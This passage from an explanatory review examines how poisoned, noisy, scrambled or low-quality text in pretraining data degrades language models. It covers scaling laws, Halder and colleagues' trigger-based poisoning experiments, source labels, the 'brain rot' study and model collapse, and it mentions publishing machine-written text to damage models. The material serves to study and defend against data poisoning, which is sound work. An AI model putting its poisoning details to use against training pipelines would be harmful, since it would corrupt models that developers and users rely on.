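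This may be why Mohri and colleagues' random text did so little harm to larger models. A model can immediately distinguish random text from useful text, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's junk was fluent and looked exactly like the useful text. The comparison is only suggestive, because Mohri and colleagues measured clean loss while Allen-Zhu and Li measured stored facts. The twentyfold figure also does not transfer to the web, because it comes from small models, invented facts and a mixture with seven times as much junk as useful text. Allen-Zhu and Li did not report what a junk share of 1% or 10% would do.

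The damage may not shrink smoothly as the share of junk falls. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that what a model learns from one source in a mixture can change abruptly with the model's size and that source's share. Near such a threshold, a little extra junk could keep a model from learning much of what it would otherwise have learned from a small, fact-rich source, while the same amount would make no difference away from the threshold.

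### Interference during training

Even if a model has spare capacity, training has to find good parameter values, and poisoned text affects that search. Each training step adjusts the parameters to fit a whole batch of texts, so if the batch contains poisoned text, the step is a compromise between fitting that text and fitting the rest.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, calculate where this leads if training runs to completion. Near the best parameter values for clean text, the clean loss has the shape of a bowl. For a single parameter, their formula for the added clean loss reduces to

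$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2 g^2}{2h}$$

Here $g$ is how strongly the poison pulls on the parameter, and $h$ is how steeply the clean loss rises as the parameter moves away from its best value. The parameter moves by a distance proportional to the poison rate ε. Because the clean loss is almost flat near its minimum, it rises only with the square of that distance, so halving the poison rate cuts the harm to a quarter. If $g$ and $h$ are both 1, a poison rate of 1% adds 0.00005 nats to the clean loss.

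The steepness $h$ matters as much as the poison rate. Where clean text gives little information about the right value of a parameter, $h$ is small, and the same pull moves the parameter further and does more harm. If $h$ were 0.01 instead of 1, the added loss would be 0.005 nats. In a model with many parameters, poison does the most harm when it pulls in directions that clean text constrains only weakly.

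When Halder and colleagues trained language models with random poison, the harm followed a non-integer power of ε instead of the square law. They attribute this to real training runs stopping before clean text has determined the weakly constrained directions, which are slow to learn. Poison has the most effect in those directions. They describe the link between their theory and real training as a hypothesis that remains to be established.

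They also found an exact solution for a simplified model in which a learner estimates many separate quantities and each training example carries information about only one of them. The learner limits the influence of extreme examples. If it has only a few clean examples of each quantity, a single poisoned example can spoil one estimate and leave the rest untouched. If it has many, the poison affects every estimate, but only slightly. In one version of the model, cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 cuts the harm by a factor of 100 when clean examples are plentiful, but only by a factor of 10 when they are scarce. A very low poison rate is therefore less reassuring for subjects on which little has been written, as the rare disease example also suggested.

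### Source labels

If text does harm because a model cannot tell it apart from useful text, a developer could label the useful text. Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful biography, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph. This reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold, and removed it when each fact appeared 300 times (last two rows of the table). The model was not told that the token marked quality, but during training it learned to favour the labelled text, which contained facts worth learning.

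Later, *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on real web text. The researchers put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training, then removed the names for the last 10% so that the model would work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 points on ten benchmarks. A standard model scored 55.7 with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Gains also appeared at four model sizes and with three text collections, which is stronger evidence than a one-point difference between single runs. Replacing the domain names with meaningless codes also worked, so the benefit came mainly from grouping pages by source.

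Results from the same model show how strongly labels can separate kinds of text. When Gao and colleagues put the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, in front of common-sense questions, the model answered 53.6% correctly. With the address of a trivia site and the same parameters, it answered 60.9% correctly. In the formula for $w(x)$, the label is an early part of the prefix, and it shifts the weight from one kind of writing to another.

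A label has to be precise to be useful. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model given full web addresses during training needed only 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark performance of ordinary training on 100 billion, but that quality scores and topic labels did not speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failure to coarse labels. Pages in its training collection were sorted into only three quality grades, which did not help, while a scale at least ten times finer worked about as well as web addresses. Giving the model both the address and the fine score did not help further. However, the collection had already excluded pages with low scores, so these experiments do not show whether a coarse label would help a model disregard junk.

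*Introspective X Training* (2026) goes beyond scores and attaches a model's written criticism to each document, as an alternative to filtering out poor text. *MAPLE* (2026) reports a modest but consistent benefit from keeping the source of news articles in the training text, on questions whose right answer depends on the place. Its explanation is that a label helps when several continuations are valid and the source indicates which one applies. For example, the answer to "Who is the president?" depends on the country and the date.

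These studies tested ordinary web text, so the only direct evidence that a label protects a model against junk is Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies. Labels can also do harm. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring the hidden source of a text from a short prompt, but better at the final task when the prompt was long. Many questions to a chatbot are short and come without a label. A domain name also cannot separate a false page from the true ones on the same site, and a quality score can do so only if the system that assigns it detects the falsehood.

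## How far does performance fall when meaningless text is mixed in?

Experimenters can make meaningless text in exact amounts, so it works well for measuring how clean loss depends on the poison rate. The results also provide a baseline for human-looking text, since anyone who claims that fluent text is an effective poison should be able to show that it does more harm than random characters at the same rate.

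### Random tokens

Ru and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText, about 8 billion tokens from web pages. They added random tokens until these made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. Most tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely to be drawn, but about 100 were more likely, to imitate the garbled text that web crawlers pick up. All the models trained for the same number of steps.

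Loss on clean OpenWebText rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. If the clean loss was about 3 nats, which is plausible for a model of this size, the increases are 0.006 and 0.03 nats. Judging by the differences between seeds reported earlier, one pair of runs is enough to establish the larger increase but perhaps not the smaller one.

Some of this gap arises because noise displaced clean text, as the models trained with noise had no extra steps. The gap was even smaller when Ru and colleagues compared models that had read equal amounts of clean text. Displacement probably did little harm here anyway. If each batch held 640 full-length sequences, every model read about 197 billion tokens, roughly 25 times the size of OpenWebText. Missing a fifth of so many repeat readings harms a model much less than missing a fifth of its only reading.

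The result also depended on the test text. On scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, the models trained with noise had a lower loss than the clean model. Ru and colleagues suggest that noise may make a model more robust to unfamiliar text, but they trained only one model on each mixture, so the evidence for this is weak at best.

They also warn that noise can harm performance on practical tasks even when the loss hardly changes. To test this, they kept each model's parameters fixed and trained a small classifier on its internal representations of text. The four tasks included judging whether a review was favourable.

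| Noise in pretraining | Average accuracy, linear classifier | Average accuracy, small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| 1%, whole vocabulary | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| 5%, whole vocabulary | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| 20%, whole vocabulary | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| 5%, narrow range of tokens | 69.8% | 71.1% |

The warning is based on the last row. The model trained on narrow-range noise had a lower clean loss than the model trained on 5% ordinary noise, yet its accuracy with a linear classifier was 1.4 points below that of the clean model. More than half of that drop came from one of the four tasks, and it disappeared with the slightly more powerful classifier. Ordinary noise did no visible damage even at 20%. This is weak evidence that meaningless text harms practical tasks, but it shows that a lower loss does not guarantee better accuracy.

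The explanation that Ru and colleagues give for the small rise in loss, introduced earlier, assumes that noise and real writing share no prefixes. It also yields a formula for how much noise a model can ignore. Let $p_c$ be the typical probability that a clean model gives to the next token of clean text, and $p_n$ the same for noise. Suppose that the model can raise $p_n$ only by giving up $k$ times as much of $p_c$. Fitting the noise then makes the model worse on the mixture as a whole, as long as

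$$\varepsilon \le \frac{k\,p_n}{p_c + k\,p_n}$$

Ru and colleagues show that $k$ grows at least in proportion to $1/p_n$, so the product $k\,p_n$ does not approach zero when the noise is hard to predict. If the product is about 1 and the clean loss is 3 nats, so that $p_c$ is about 0.05, the threshold is about 95%. On these assumptions, the best model for a mixture with 20% noise is the same as the best model for clean text, so the noise should do no harm. The harm in the experiments would then have to come from displacement or from the training process. The argument covers neither, because Ru and colleagues analyse only the best possible model and not how training approaches it.

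### Scrambled documents

Subramanyam and colleagues damaged real documents instead of adding pure noise. They took between 10% and 50% of the documents in samples of C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages, and swapped half the tokens in each chosen document for random ones. They trained a small model, with about 100 million parameters judging by its published dimensions, on 0.1, 1 or 10 billion tokens, and ran every combination three times with different samples. They then fitted an extended version of the Chinchilla law:

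$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta} Q^{\gamma}} + E$$

$Q$, the data quality, is the share of undamaged documents, so it is 0.9 when 10% are corrupted. The exponent γ measures how sensitive the loss is to quality. The fits gave γ between 0.39 and 0.40, and β, the exponent for the amount of data, was also about 0.40. With γ at 0.40, corrupting 10% of the documents raises the middle term by about 4%. For 10 billion tokens, this adds 0.007 nats to the predicted loss, and the measured increase was 0.009 nats.

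Simple theories give exponents of 1 or 2 for how corruption reduces the effective amount of data. The formula raises this amount to the power β, so the number to compare with those exponents is γ/β, which is about 1. Subramanyam and colleagues instead compare γ itself, and conclude that language models are more robust than the theories suggest. With γ/β at about 1, corrupting 10% of the documents does as much harm as losing 10% of the data. Under the fitted law, then, a corrupted document is worth nothing but does no harm beyond taking the place of a clean one. In a parallel translation experiment, where they blanked out tokens instead of swapping them, γ/β was about 0.7, so corrupting 10% of the sentence pairs did only as much harm as losing 7% of them.

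The individual losses suggest more harm than the fitted law does. The table gives the average increase over three runs, calculated from the published values.

| Documents corrupted | Added loss, 0.1 billion tokens | Added loss, 1 billion tokens | Added loss, 10 billion tokens | Most that displacement could add at 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.058 | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| 20% | 0.107 | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
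| 30% | 0.158 | 0.062 | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| 50% | 0.298 | 0.129 | 0.087 | 0.073 |

The last column comes from the clean runs alone. Going from 1 to 10 billion clean tokens lowered the loss by 0.242 nats, compared with 0.579 for the previous tenfold increase, so the curve was flattening. The last doubling, from 5 to 10 billion tokens, must therefore have lowered the loss by less than 0.073 nats, its proportional share of the 0.242 on a logarithmic scale. Leaving out half the data should raise the loss by at most that much, but corrupting half the documents raised it by 0.087.

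With 10 billion tokens and at least 30% corruption, the model would probably have done better without the damaged documents, so by this estimate they had negative value, even though half of their tokens were intact. The increase beyond what displacement explains is only 0.010 to 0.014 nats, but the three runs at each setting differed by no more than 0.01, and the pattern is the same at 25% and 40% corruption. At 10% corruption, displacement alone could explain the whole increase.

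These documents may have done more harm than pure noise because they are harder to separate from real writing. A half-scrambled document can start like a normal one, which violates the assumption that noise and real text share no prefixes. The model was also small for its 10 billion tokens, and a small model has less capacity to learn a second kind of text.

The fitted law doesn't capture this because, under it, the harm from corruption shrinks as fast as the benefit of extra data. At 50% corruption and 10 billion tokens, it predicts an increase of 0.050 nats, but the measured increase is 0.087. Extrapolating the law to trillions of tokens could understate the harm even more.

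A badly chosen learning rate can almost entirely hide the effect of corruption. Subramanyam and colleagues found γ values of 0.39 and 0.40 at two sensible learning rates. When they lowered the learning rate a hundredfold, γ fell to 0.04, presumably because the model had learned too little for bad data to do much harm.

### A power law in the poison rate

Halder and colleagues studied how general degradation grows with the poison rate. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on C4. The models were built in the style of OLMo, an openly published family. For each poison rate, they compared the poisoned model's perplexity on held-out clean text with that of a matched baseline. They chose higher rates than researchers use for backdoors because they were looking for overall damage.

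Each poisoned text imitated a chat in which the user's message contained a fixed trigger, one rare character repeated ten times. In one set of experiments, the assistant replied with gibberish, random characters generated from 256 bytes. In another, it replied with a French translation of the first 300 tokens of an English document. A model that needs to predict only English learns little from French, even though the text is meaningful. The test text was ordinary C4, so the results measure general degradation rather than the response to the trigger.

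A script inserted the poisoned texts among the clean documents without deleting any. But the poisoned model and its baseline trained on the same total number of tokens, so the poisoned model trained on fewer clean ones, and the measured damage includes the effect of that reduction.

Perplexity rose with the poison rate for both kinds of poison. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

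$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{perplexity of poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of clean model}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed during training. With gibberish, it started near 1 in all models, then fell in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. By the end of the planned training, both $a$ and $C$ were higher in larger models. A larger model can therefore lose more performance than a smaller one at high poison rates and less at low ones.

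The models differed in training length relative to their size, which complicates the comparison between sizes. The smallest trained on about 64 tokens per parameter, and the model with 774 million parameters trained on about 21. The budget listed for the largest model, 39.9 billion tokens, is about twice what the paper's own formula gives. Since $a$ changes during training, some of the apparent effect of size may come from training length.

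The exponent $a$ determines how quickly the damage fades as the poison becomes rarer. Cutting the rate tenfold divides the damage by $10^a$, which is about 3 if $a$ is 0.5, 10 if $a$ is 1, and 100 if $a$ is 2. The table starts from an invented case in which 10% poison raises perplexity by 5%. For comparison, the last column gives the damage from displacement alone, calculated from the printed Chinchilla law for the model with 774 million parameters and 16.5 billion training tokens.

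| Poison rate | Increase in perplexity if a = 0.5 | If a = 1 | If a = 2 | Displacement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.0005% | 0.016% |

At low rates, the performance lost to displacement is proportional to ε, so displacement alone produces an exponent of 1. An exponent near 1 early in training is therefore not evidence that the poison had negative value.

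Displacement also limits how far an exponent above 1 can hold. In the column for $a = 2$, the damage at a 1% rate is less than displacement alone would cause, which is possible only if the poison is slightly useful. If the poison is worthless or worse, the exponent has to return to 1 as the rate falls. An exponent below 1 would be much more alarming, because the ratio of the total damage to the damage from displacement would grow as the poison became rarer.

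The losses that Subramanyam and colleagues published offer a rough independent check. Between 10% and 50% corruption, the increase in perplexity corresponds to an exponent of about 1.1 for 0.1 billion training tokens, 1.3 for 1 billion and 1.4 for 10 billion. Here too, the exponent is not a whole number and changes with the amount of training. But it rises with more training, while in the smaller models that Halder and colleagues trained it fell, even though this model is smaller than any of theirs. The trends may differ because the poison was different.

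Over such high poison rates, displacement of clean text would by itself give an exponent of about 1.25, because each further loss of clean text lowers performance more than the one before. A fractional exponent fitted to high poison rates may therefore be due to displacement alone.

### Why a smooth response gives a square law

Halder and colleagues find a fractional exponent surprising because of a theorem they prove. The theorem covers the case behind the square law given earlier, in which training runs to completion and the clean loss is bowl-shaped. It also assumes that the training loss is a smooth enough function of the parameters to be described by a power series.

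A little poison then moves a parameter θ away from $\theta_0$, its best value for clean text, by an amount that is itself a power series in ε:

$$\theta_\varepsilon - \theta_0 = c_1\varepsilon + c_2\varepsilon^2 + \dots$$

The added clean loss depends on the square and higher powers of this shift, so it is also a power series in ε. The series has only whole-number powers, normally starting with ε², which rules out an exponent such as 0.7 or 1.3.

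A real training run does not meet all the conditions, because it stops before the parameters reach their best values and uses a limited amount of text. The clean loss therefore still has a slope when training ends, and poison that moves the parameters along this slope changes the loss in proportion to ε. Stopping early can explain an exponent of 1, but not a true fractional exponent, so Halder and colleagues looked for a mechanism that is not smooth in ε.

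### How rare, extreme examples change the exponent

The proposed mechanism needs heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are rare but common enough to matter. Personal wealth is one example. A survey can badly underestimate average wealth if it leaves out the few richest people, but if it accepts every answer, one false claim to be a billionaire can ruin the estimate.

A cautious learner might cap every value at some limit τ. A low limit discards real information from the extremes. A high limit gives each false value more influence. Suppose that the error from the discarded information shrinks as $\tau^{-r}$ while the error from the poison grows as $\varepsilon\tau^{s}$. The best limit balances the two errors. It grows as the poison becomes rarer, and the resulting damage, which is the square of the total error, follows a power law with the exponent

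$$a = \frac{2r}{r+s}$$

When $r$ and $s$ are both 1, the total error is $1/\tau + \varepsilon\tau$, which is smallest at $\tau = 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With 1% poison, the best limit is 10, the total error is 0.2 and its square is 0.04. With 0.01% poison, the best limit is 100, the total error is 0.02 and its square is 0.0004. Cutting the poison a hundredfold therefore reduces the damage, measured as squared error, a hundredfold, so $a$ is 1. A smooth response would have reduced it ten-thousandfold. The smooth argument fails because the best limit goes to infinity as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

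If extreme values are so rare that capping does almost no harm, $r$ is very large and $a$ returns to 2. Capping therefore produces a fractional exponent only if the data also have heavy tails.

Halder and colleagues calculate the exponent exactly for the simplified learner described earlier, which estimates many separate quantities, each from its own examples. In that model, the probability that a clean value exceeds $u$ falls as $u^{-q}$, so a smaller $q$ means heavier tails.

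| Tail exponent q | a with plenty of clean examples per quantity | a with few clean examples per quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.67 |

The formulas behind the columns are $2 - 2/q$ and $q/(q+2)$. With plenty of clean examples, the poison shifts every estimate by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon\tau$, so its contribution to the damage is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\tau^2$. With few clean examples, it shifts only a fraction of the estimates, proportional to $\varepsilon$, each by an amount proportional to $\tau$, so its contribution is proportional to $\varepsilon\tau^2$. Because $\varepsilon$ is not squared in this second case, the damage falls more slowly as the poison becomes rarer. Simulations of the learner matched both formulas for $q$ between 1.5 and 4.

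However, the poison in this simplified model is unusually well targeted. Each poisoned example carries a false value that grows with the limit τ, so a more tolerant learner gets more extreme poison. The gibberish in the language-model experiments did not adapt to the learner in this way.

### From the theory to language models

A language model has no explicit limit τ, but Halder and colleagues propose that training time plays the same role. A model learns slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat, so stopping after a given time has much the same effect as ignoring every direction flatter than some threshold. Longer training lets the model learn more from clean text but also gives the poison more time to move the parameters in the flat directions.

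This produces a fractional exponent only if very flat directions are common. Halder and colleagues checked this in a model with 168 million parameters after 3 billion tokens of training. They estimated that the share of directions flatter than a given threshold only halves when the threshold falls eightfold, so there is a long tail of nearly flat directions. This supports one part of the theory, but they assume the other parts, including how strongly the poison pulls in those directions and how long training must last.

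The way they measured the exponent also does not match their theory. For a fixed training time, their formula for the added loss is the sum of several terms proportional to ε and one proportional to ε². The formula gives the fractional exponent only when they compare runs of different lengths, with longer training at lower poison rates. But each of their measured curves compares different poison rates at about the same training time.

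If all the terms are positive, the exponent on such a curve must lie between 1 and 2. Over a limited range of rates, the sum can easily look like a fractional power. For example, $0.1\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2$ grows about eighteenfold between a rate of 1% and a rate of 10%, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.26. Such a sum might fully explain the results for the larger models, where the exponent rose above 1, but it cannot explain those for the smaller models, where the exponent started near 1 and fell.

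### What the poison was like

The poison in these experiments was easy to recognise because the trigger, a run of a character that ordinary web pages hardly ever contain, appeared before the reply. By the ideal-learner bound derived earlier, any poison does almost no harm to a perfect learner's performance on clean text, and here even a modest learner could tell poisoned text from clean text. The damage that Halder and colleagues measured probably came from displacement, limited capacity or interference during training. They did not test how much a false but ordinary-looking sentence might confuse a model.

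The training data may also have repeated each poisoned text many times. The script drew on a pool of 100,000 poisoned texts. If these averaged 300 tokens, the pool held 30 million tokens. For the 774-million-parameter model, a poison rate of 1% requires 165 million poisoned tokens, so each text would appear five or six times, or about 55 times at a rate of 10%. Each text would appear less often if the script built a new pool for each data file, which is possible because the random seed depended on the file name.

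In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies, varied junk text did a great deal of damage, but constantly repeated junk did no measurable damage. Gibberish that never repeated might therefore do more harm than these experiments suggest.

Repetition could also explain the low exponents in the smaller models. A higher poison rate means more repetition, which makes the poison easier to learn, so each additional poisoned token might do less damage. The pool could also take up much of a small model's memory. Storing 100,000 random strings of 256 bytes requires up to 205 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the highest storage rate that Allen-Zhu and Li found, the smallest model could hold 270 million bits and the largest about 2.6 billion. Halder and colleagues did not test this explanation. A simple test would use a fresh poisoned text for every insertion.

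Differences between training runs add further uncertainty, especially at low rates. If the true increase in perplexity is 1.7% at a poison rate of 10% and 0.16% at a rate of 1%, as displacement alone would predict for the 774-million-parameter model, the exponent is about 1. If chance raises the second figure by 0.1 percentage points, the exponent appears to be 0.8, and if chance lowers it by the same amount, 1.45. Errors of this size are plausible, because the standard deviation of loss between clean runs reported earlier reached 0.0032 nats, or about 0.3% of perplexity. Halder and colleagues describe one poisoned model and one clean baseline for each rate. Fitting a curve to several rates reduces the problem, and so does their pooling of nearby checkpoints, but checkpoints from the same run share that run's random error.

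### Very low poison rates

Bad text that someone publishes on the open web would probably make up far less than 1% of a training set. Halder and colleagues say this range needs further experiments, and their theory suggests the exponent could change there. They expect the power law to hold only while ε is larger than the ratio of a model's effective number of parameters to its effective amount of data. Below that ratio, the case with few clean examples per quantity may apply. Its exponent is lower whenever $q$ is above about 1.24, so the damage would shrink more slowly as ε falls than measurements at higher rates suggest.

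Forecasts depend heavily on the exponent. If 10% poison raises perplexity by 5%, an exponent of 1 implies an increase of 0.0005% at 0.001% poison, while an exponent of 0.5 implies 0.05%, a hundred times as much. Even the larger increase is only about 0.0005 nats, smaller than most of the differences between clean runs reported earlier.

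## Does fluent but empty text do more harm than noise?

Much of the web is fluent text that teaches little, such as engagement bait, filler and machine-written copies of ordinary prose. Such text might do more harm than random characters because a model cannot easily tell it from useful writing. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, fluent junk biographies reduced the knowledge a model stored by a factor of about 20. But each biography contained arbitrary new details, which most filler lacks. No published experiment seems to compare noise and fluent filler at the same rates in the same model.

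### The brain-rot study

The most widely reported evidence comes from Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), who further trained four finished chat models on posts from Twitter/X in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Under the quality definition, GPT-4o-mini classified clickbait, conspiracy theories and boasts about lifestyle as junk, and thoughtful or informative posts as controls. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 76% of a sample.

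Each training set held 1.22 million tokens, and the models were trained on it three times over. They were then briefly tuned to follow instructions, using 5,000 examples. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive of the four models. The reasoning test is ARC-Challenge with a prompt to think step by step. The long-context test, RULER, measures how well a model finds and combines information in a long text, here about 4,000 tokens.

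| Share of junk | Reasoning, engagement definition | Long context, engagement definition | Reasoning, quality definition | Long context, quality definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

The drop from 72.1 to 57.2 is far too large to be due to chance on a test of 1,172 questions. The drop was smaller in the other models. When trained only on engagement junk, Qwen2.5 7B scored 83.5 on reasoning, against 88.0 for its control, and Qwen3 4B scored 86.4, against 90.3. On long context, Qwen3 4B lost less than a point, while the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, fell from 67.8 to 47.6.

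Lower proportions of junk did much less harm. At 20% engagement junk, Llama lost nothing on long context and 0.9 points on reasoning, which is within the usual noise. Junk by the quality definition, which is closer to what most people mean by empty text, did visible harm only when it made up the whole training set. The intermediate figures are also uncertain. Xing and colleagues report a second set of scores for what seem to be the same engagement mixtures, where the long-context score at 50% junk is 85.2 instead of 80.0.

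The 1.22 million tokens of junk were less than a ten-millionth of the amount of text used to pretrain Llama 3, which was about 15 trillion tokens according to *Position*, a critique of research on synthetic data by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025). The dose was still heavy in the relevant sense, because at 100% the junk was the only text in a late stage of training. The experiment does not show what the same posts would do if a developer scattered them through pretraining.

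### How much of the harm came from the junk

Continued training can damage a finished chat model whatever text is used. To check this, Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same amount of C4, the cleaned web text used in several experiments above, and with randomly chosen tweets.

| Text used for the extra training | Reasoning | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Long, unpopular tweets (engagement control) | 72.1 | 89.7 |
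| C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Short, popular tweets (engagement junk) | 57.2 | 71.0 |

Training on C4 lowered the model's reasoning score by 10.6 points, just over half of the 20-point drop from training on junk. Even good web text therefore had negative value by the strict definition, since the model would have done better without it. The harm specific to junk is the difference between the junk and C4 rows, about 9 points on reasoning and 19 on long context.

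The learning rate mattered even more. At a tenth of the usual rate, training on junk left the long-context score only 4 points below the control. At ten times the usual rate, the model trained on control tweets scored 40.3, compared with 71.0 for the junk-trained model at the usual rate.

It is also unclear whether the text's emptiness caused the harm. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by length alone, short posts lowered the long-context score by 16.9 points, nearly as much as posts selected by the full engagement definition. A model trained only on short texts may just get worse at handling long ones. Selecting by popularity alone lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points, more than selecting by length did, and nobody has explained why. The junk was no more repetitive than the control text and had about as rich a vocabulary. The experiments did not include random characters cut to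 the same lengths, which would have been a useful further control.

The junk-trained model did worse on the reasoning test partly because it often skipped the reasoning that the prompt asked for, as it did in 84% of its failures. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, the gap between the junk-trained and control models on the same questions was only 4.6 points. The junk-trained model might therefore have kept some of the ability it seemed to have lost.

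Xing and colleagues tested this by having the model revise its answers after reading a critique. The model failed more often when it wrote the critiques itself. After six rounds with critiques from GPT-4o-mini, it skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model. But those critiques could also point out factual errors, so GPT-4o-mini's knowledge may explain some of the improvement.

Further training only partly repaired the damage. The researchers tried up to 50,000 instruction examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and separately up to 2.4 million tokens of C4. The best repaired models still scored 17.3 points below the original model on reasoning and 9 points below it on long context, compared with gaps of 20 and 22.9 points before the repair. This is weaker evidence of lasting damage than it seems, because C4 lowered even an undamaged model's reasoning score, so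 more of it was very unlikely to restore the original score. The amounts of repair data were also tiny compared with those used in pretraining.

The evidence for Fortune's (2025) report that junk brought out a model's "darkest traits", including psychopathy, comes largely from one model. Llama's psychopathy score on a personality questionnaire rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on engagement junk, but it also rose to 39.7 after training on the control tweets. Qwen2.5 7B's score went from 0.5 to 1.1 after engagement junk, and Qwen3 4B's fell from 21.5 to 2.1.

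The study had not passed peer review when Fortune covered it. An anonymous version, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, was submitted to ICLR 2026, and a later one added the subtitle "A Pilot Study on Twitter/X" and a warning that the results may not extend to other platforms. No independent replication seems to have appeared. The closest study is *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026), which used a similar pool, 90% junk, to compare methods of selecting clean texts. The best method chose a set that was 87.6% clean, against 65.1% for a rival, and the resulting model had a perplexity on clean text 2.8 times lower. This shows that selection is useful, but it cannot confirm that junk is harmful in itself, because every method chose the same number of texts and so each junk text took the place of a clean one.

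### Model collapse

A different worry is that models can get worse when they train on the output of earlier models, which researchers call model collapse. Model collapse became widely known in 2024, when *Nature* published a paper on it by Shumailov and colleagues.

When language models train on other models' output, rare content disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 10,000 and a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. If the next model trains on 10,000 documents generated by the first, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. The second model then can't pass it on, so the loss is permanent unless real text reintroduces the fact.

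Errors about common content can build up too. Shumailov and colleagues analysed a simple case in which a program estimates the average and spread of some real measurements, draws $n$ artificial measurements from its estimate, discards the old ones and starts again. If the real measurements have a standard deviation of 1, each round adds about $1/n$ to the expected squared error of the average. The outcome is very different if the program keeps all the earlier data, because each new batch is then a smaller part of the whole. After $t$ rounds, the expected squared errors are

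$$\text{replacing: } \frac{t}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{accumulating: } \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2}\right) < \frac{1.65}{n}$$

The formula for accumulation is approximate because it assumes that the estimated spread stays close to 1. With 100 measurements per round, the typical error after 100 rounds is 1.0 if the program replaces its data and 0.13 if it accumulates them. With more rounds, the error keeps growing under replacement but never rises much above 0.13 under accumulation.

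Schaeffer and colleagues base their criticism on this distinction. They argue that developers do not delete the real web each time they train a model, so experiments with full replacement are weak evidence about future systems. They also found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers, which explains some of the disagreement. For example, one team reported that an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. It called this collapse because the error had risen, while another team cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

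An early language-model experiment by Shumailov and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then trained later versions on the model's own output. Perplexity rose at first, then settled at 12.5% to 50% above its starting value, or about 0.12 to 0.41 nats, so the damage was serious but did not keep growing.

Replacing real data with generated text can do much more harm in a narrow field. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports five generations of fine-tuning on clinical notes, each using only the previous generation's output. Perplexity on real clinical text rose more than eightfold, and generated discharge instructions lost specific advice and used more stock phrases. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that a simple statistical model inevitably collapses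 when generated data replaces all real data, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that rare content is at real risk. *Position* (2026), a separate paper on low-resource communities, makes the same point about languages with little written text. A modest amount of generated text can outweigh the real text in such a language, and filters may mistake unusual human writing for machine output.

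### Small synthetic shares

Someone who publishes machine-written text to damage a model would be adding it to real text, probably as a small share of the total. Dohmatob and colleagues argued in 2024 that even a small synthetic share can stop a model from improving with more data, which gives the plan some theoretical support. *Context Collapse* (2026), reviewing this work, puts the share at as little as 0.1%.

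Estimating a single number shows how this can happen. Suppose that real measurements average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that synthetic ones average 0.1 and make up 1% of the data. The synthetic measurements bias the learner's estimate by 0.001, however much data it sees. Random sampling error falls to the same size after a million measurements. More data of the same mixture hardly helps after that, but the error is already very small. Unlike this learner, a language model can also treat synthetic text as a separate kind of writing.

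Dohmatob and colleagues' main language experiment used a model with 124 million parameters and a collection of children's stories. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested the claim on a much larger scale, with more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion training tokens. They compared raw web pages with pages a model had rewritten in clear prose or as questions and answers, and with "textbooks" a model had written from scratch. In one set of runs, they varied the synthetic share across ten values from 0% to 100%, including 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

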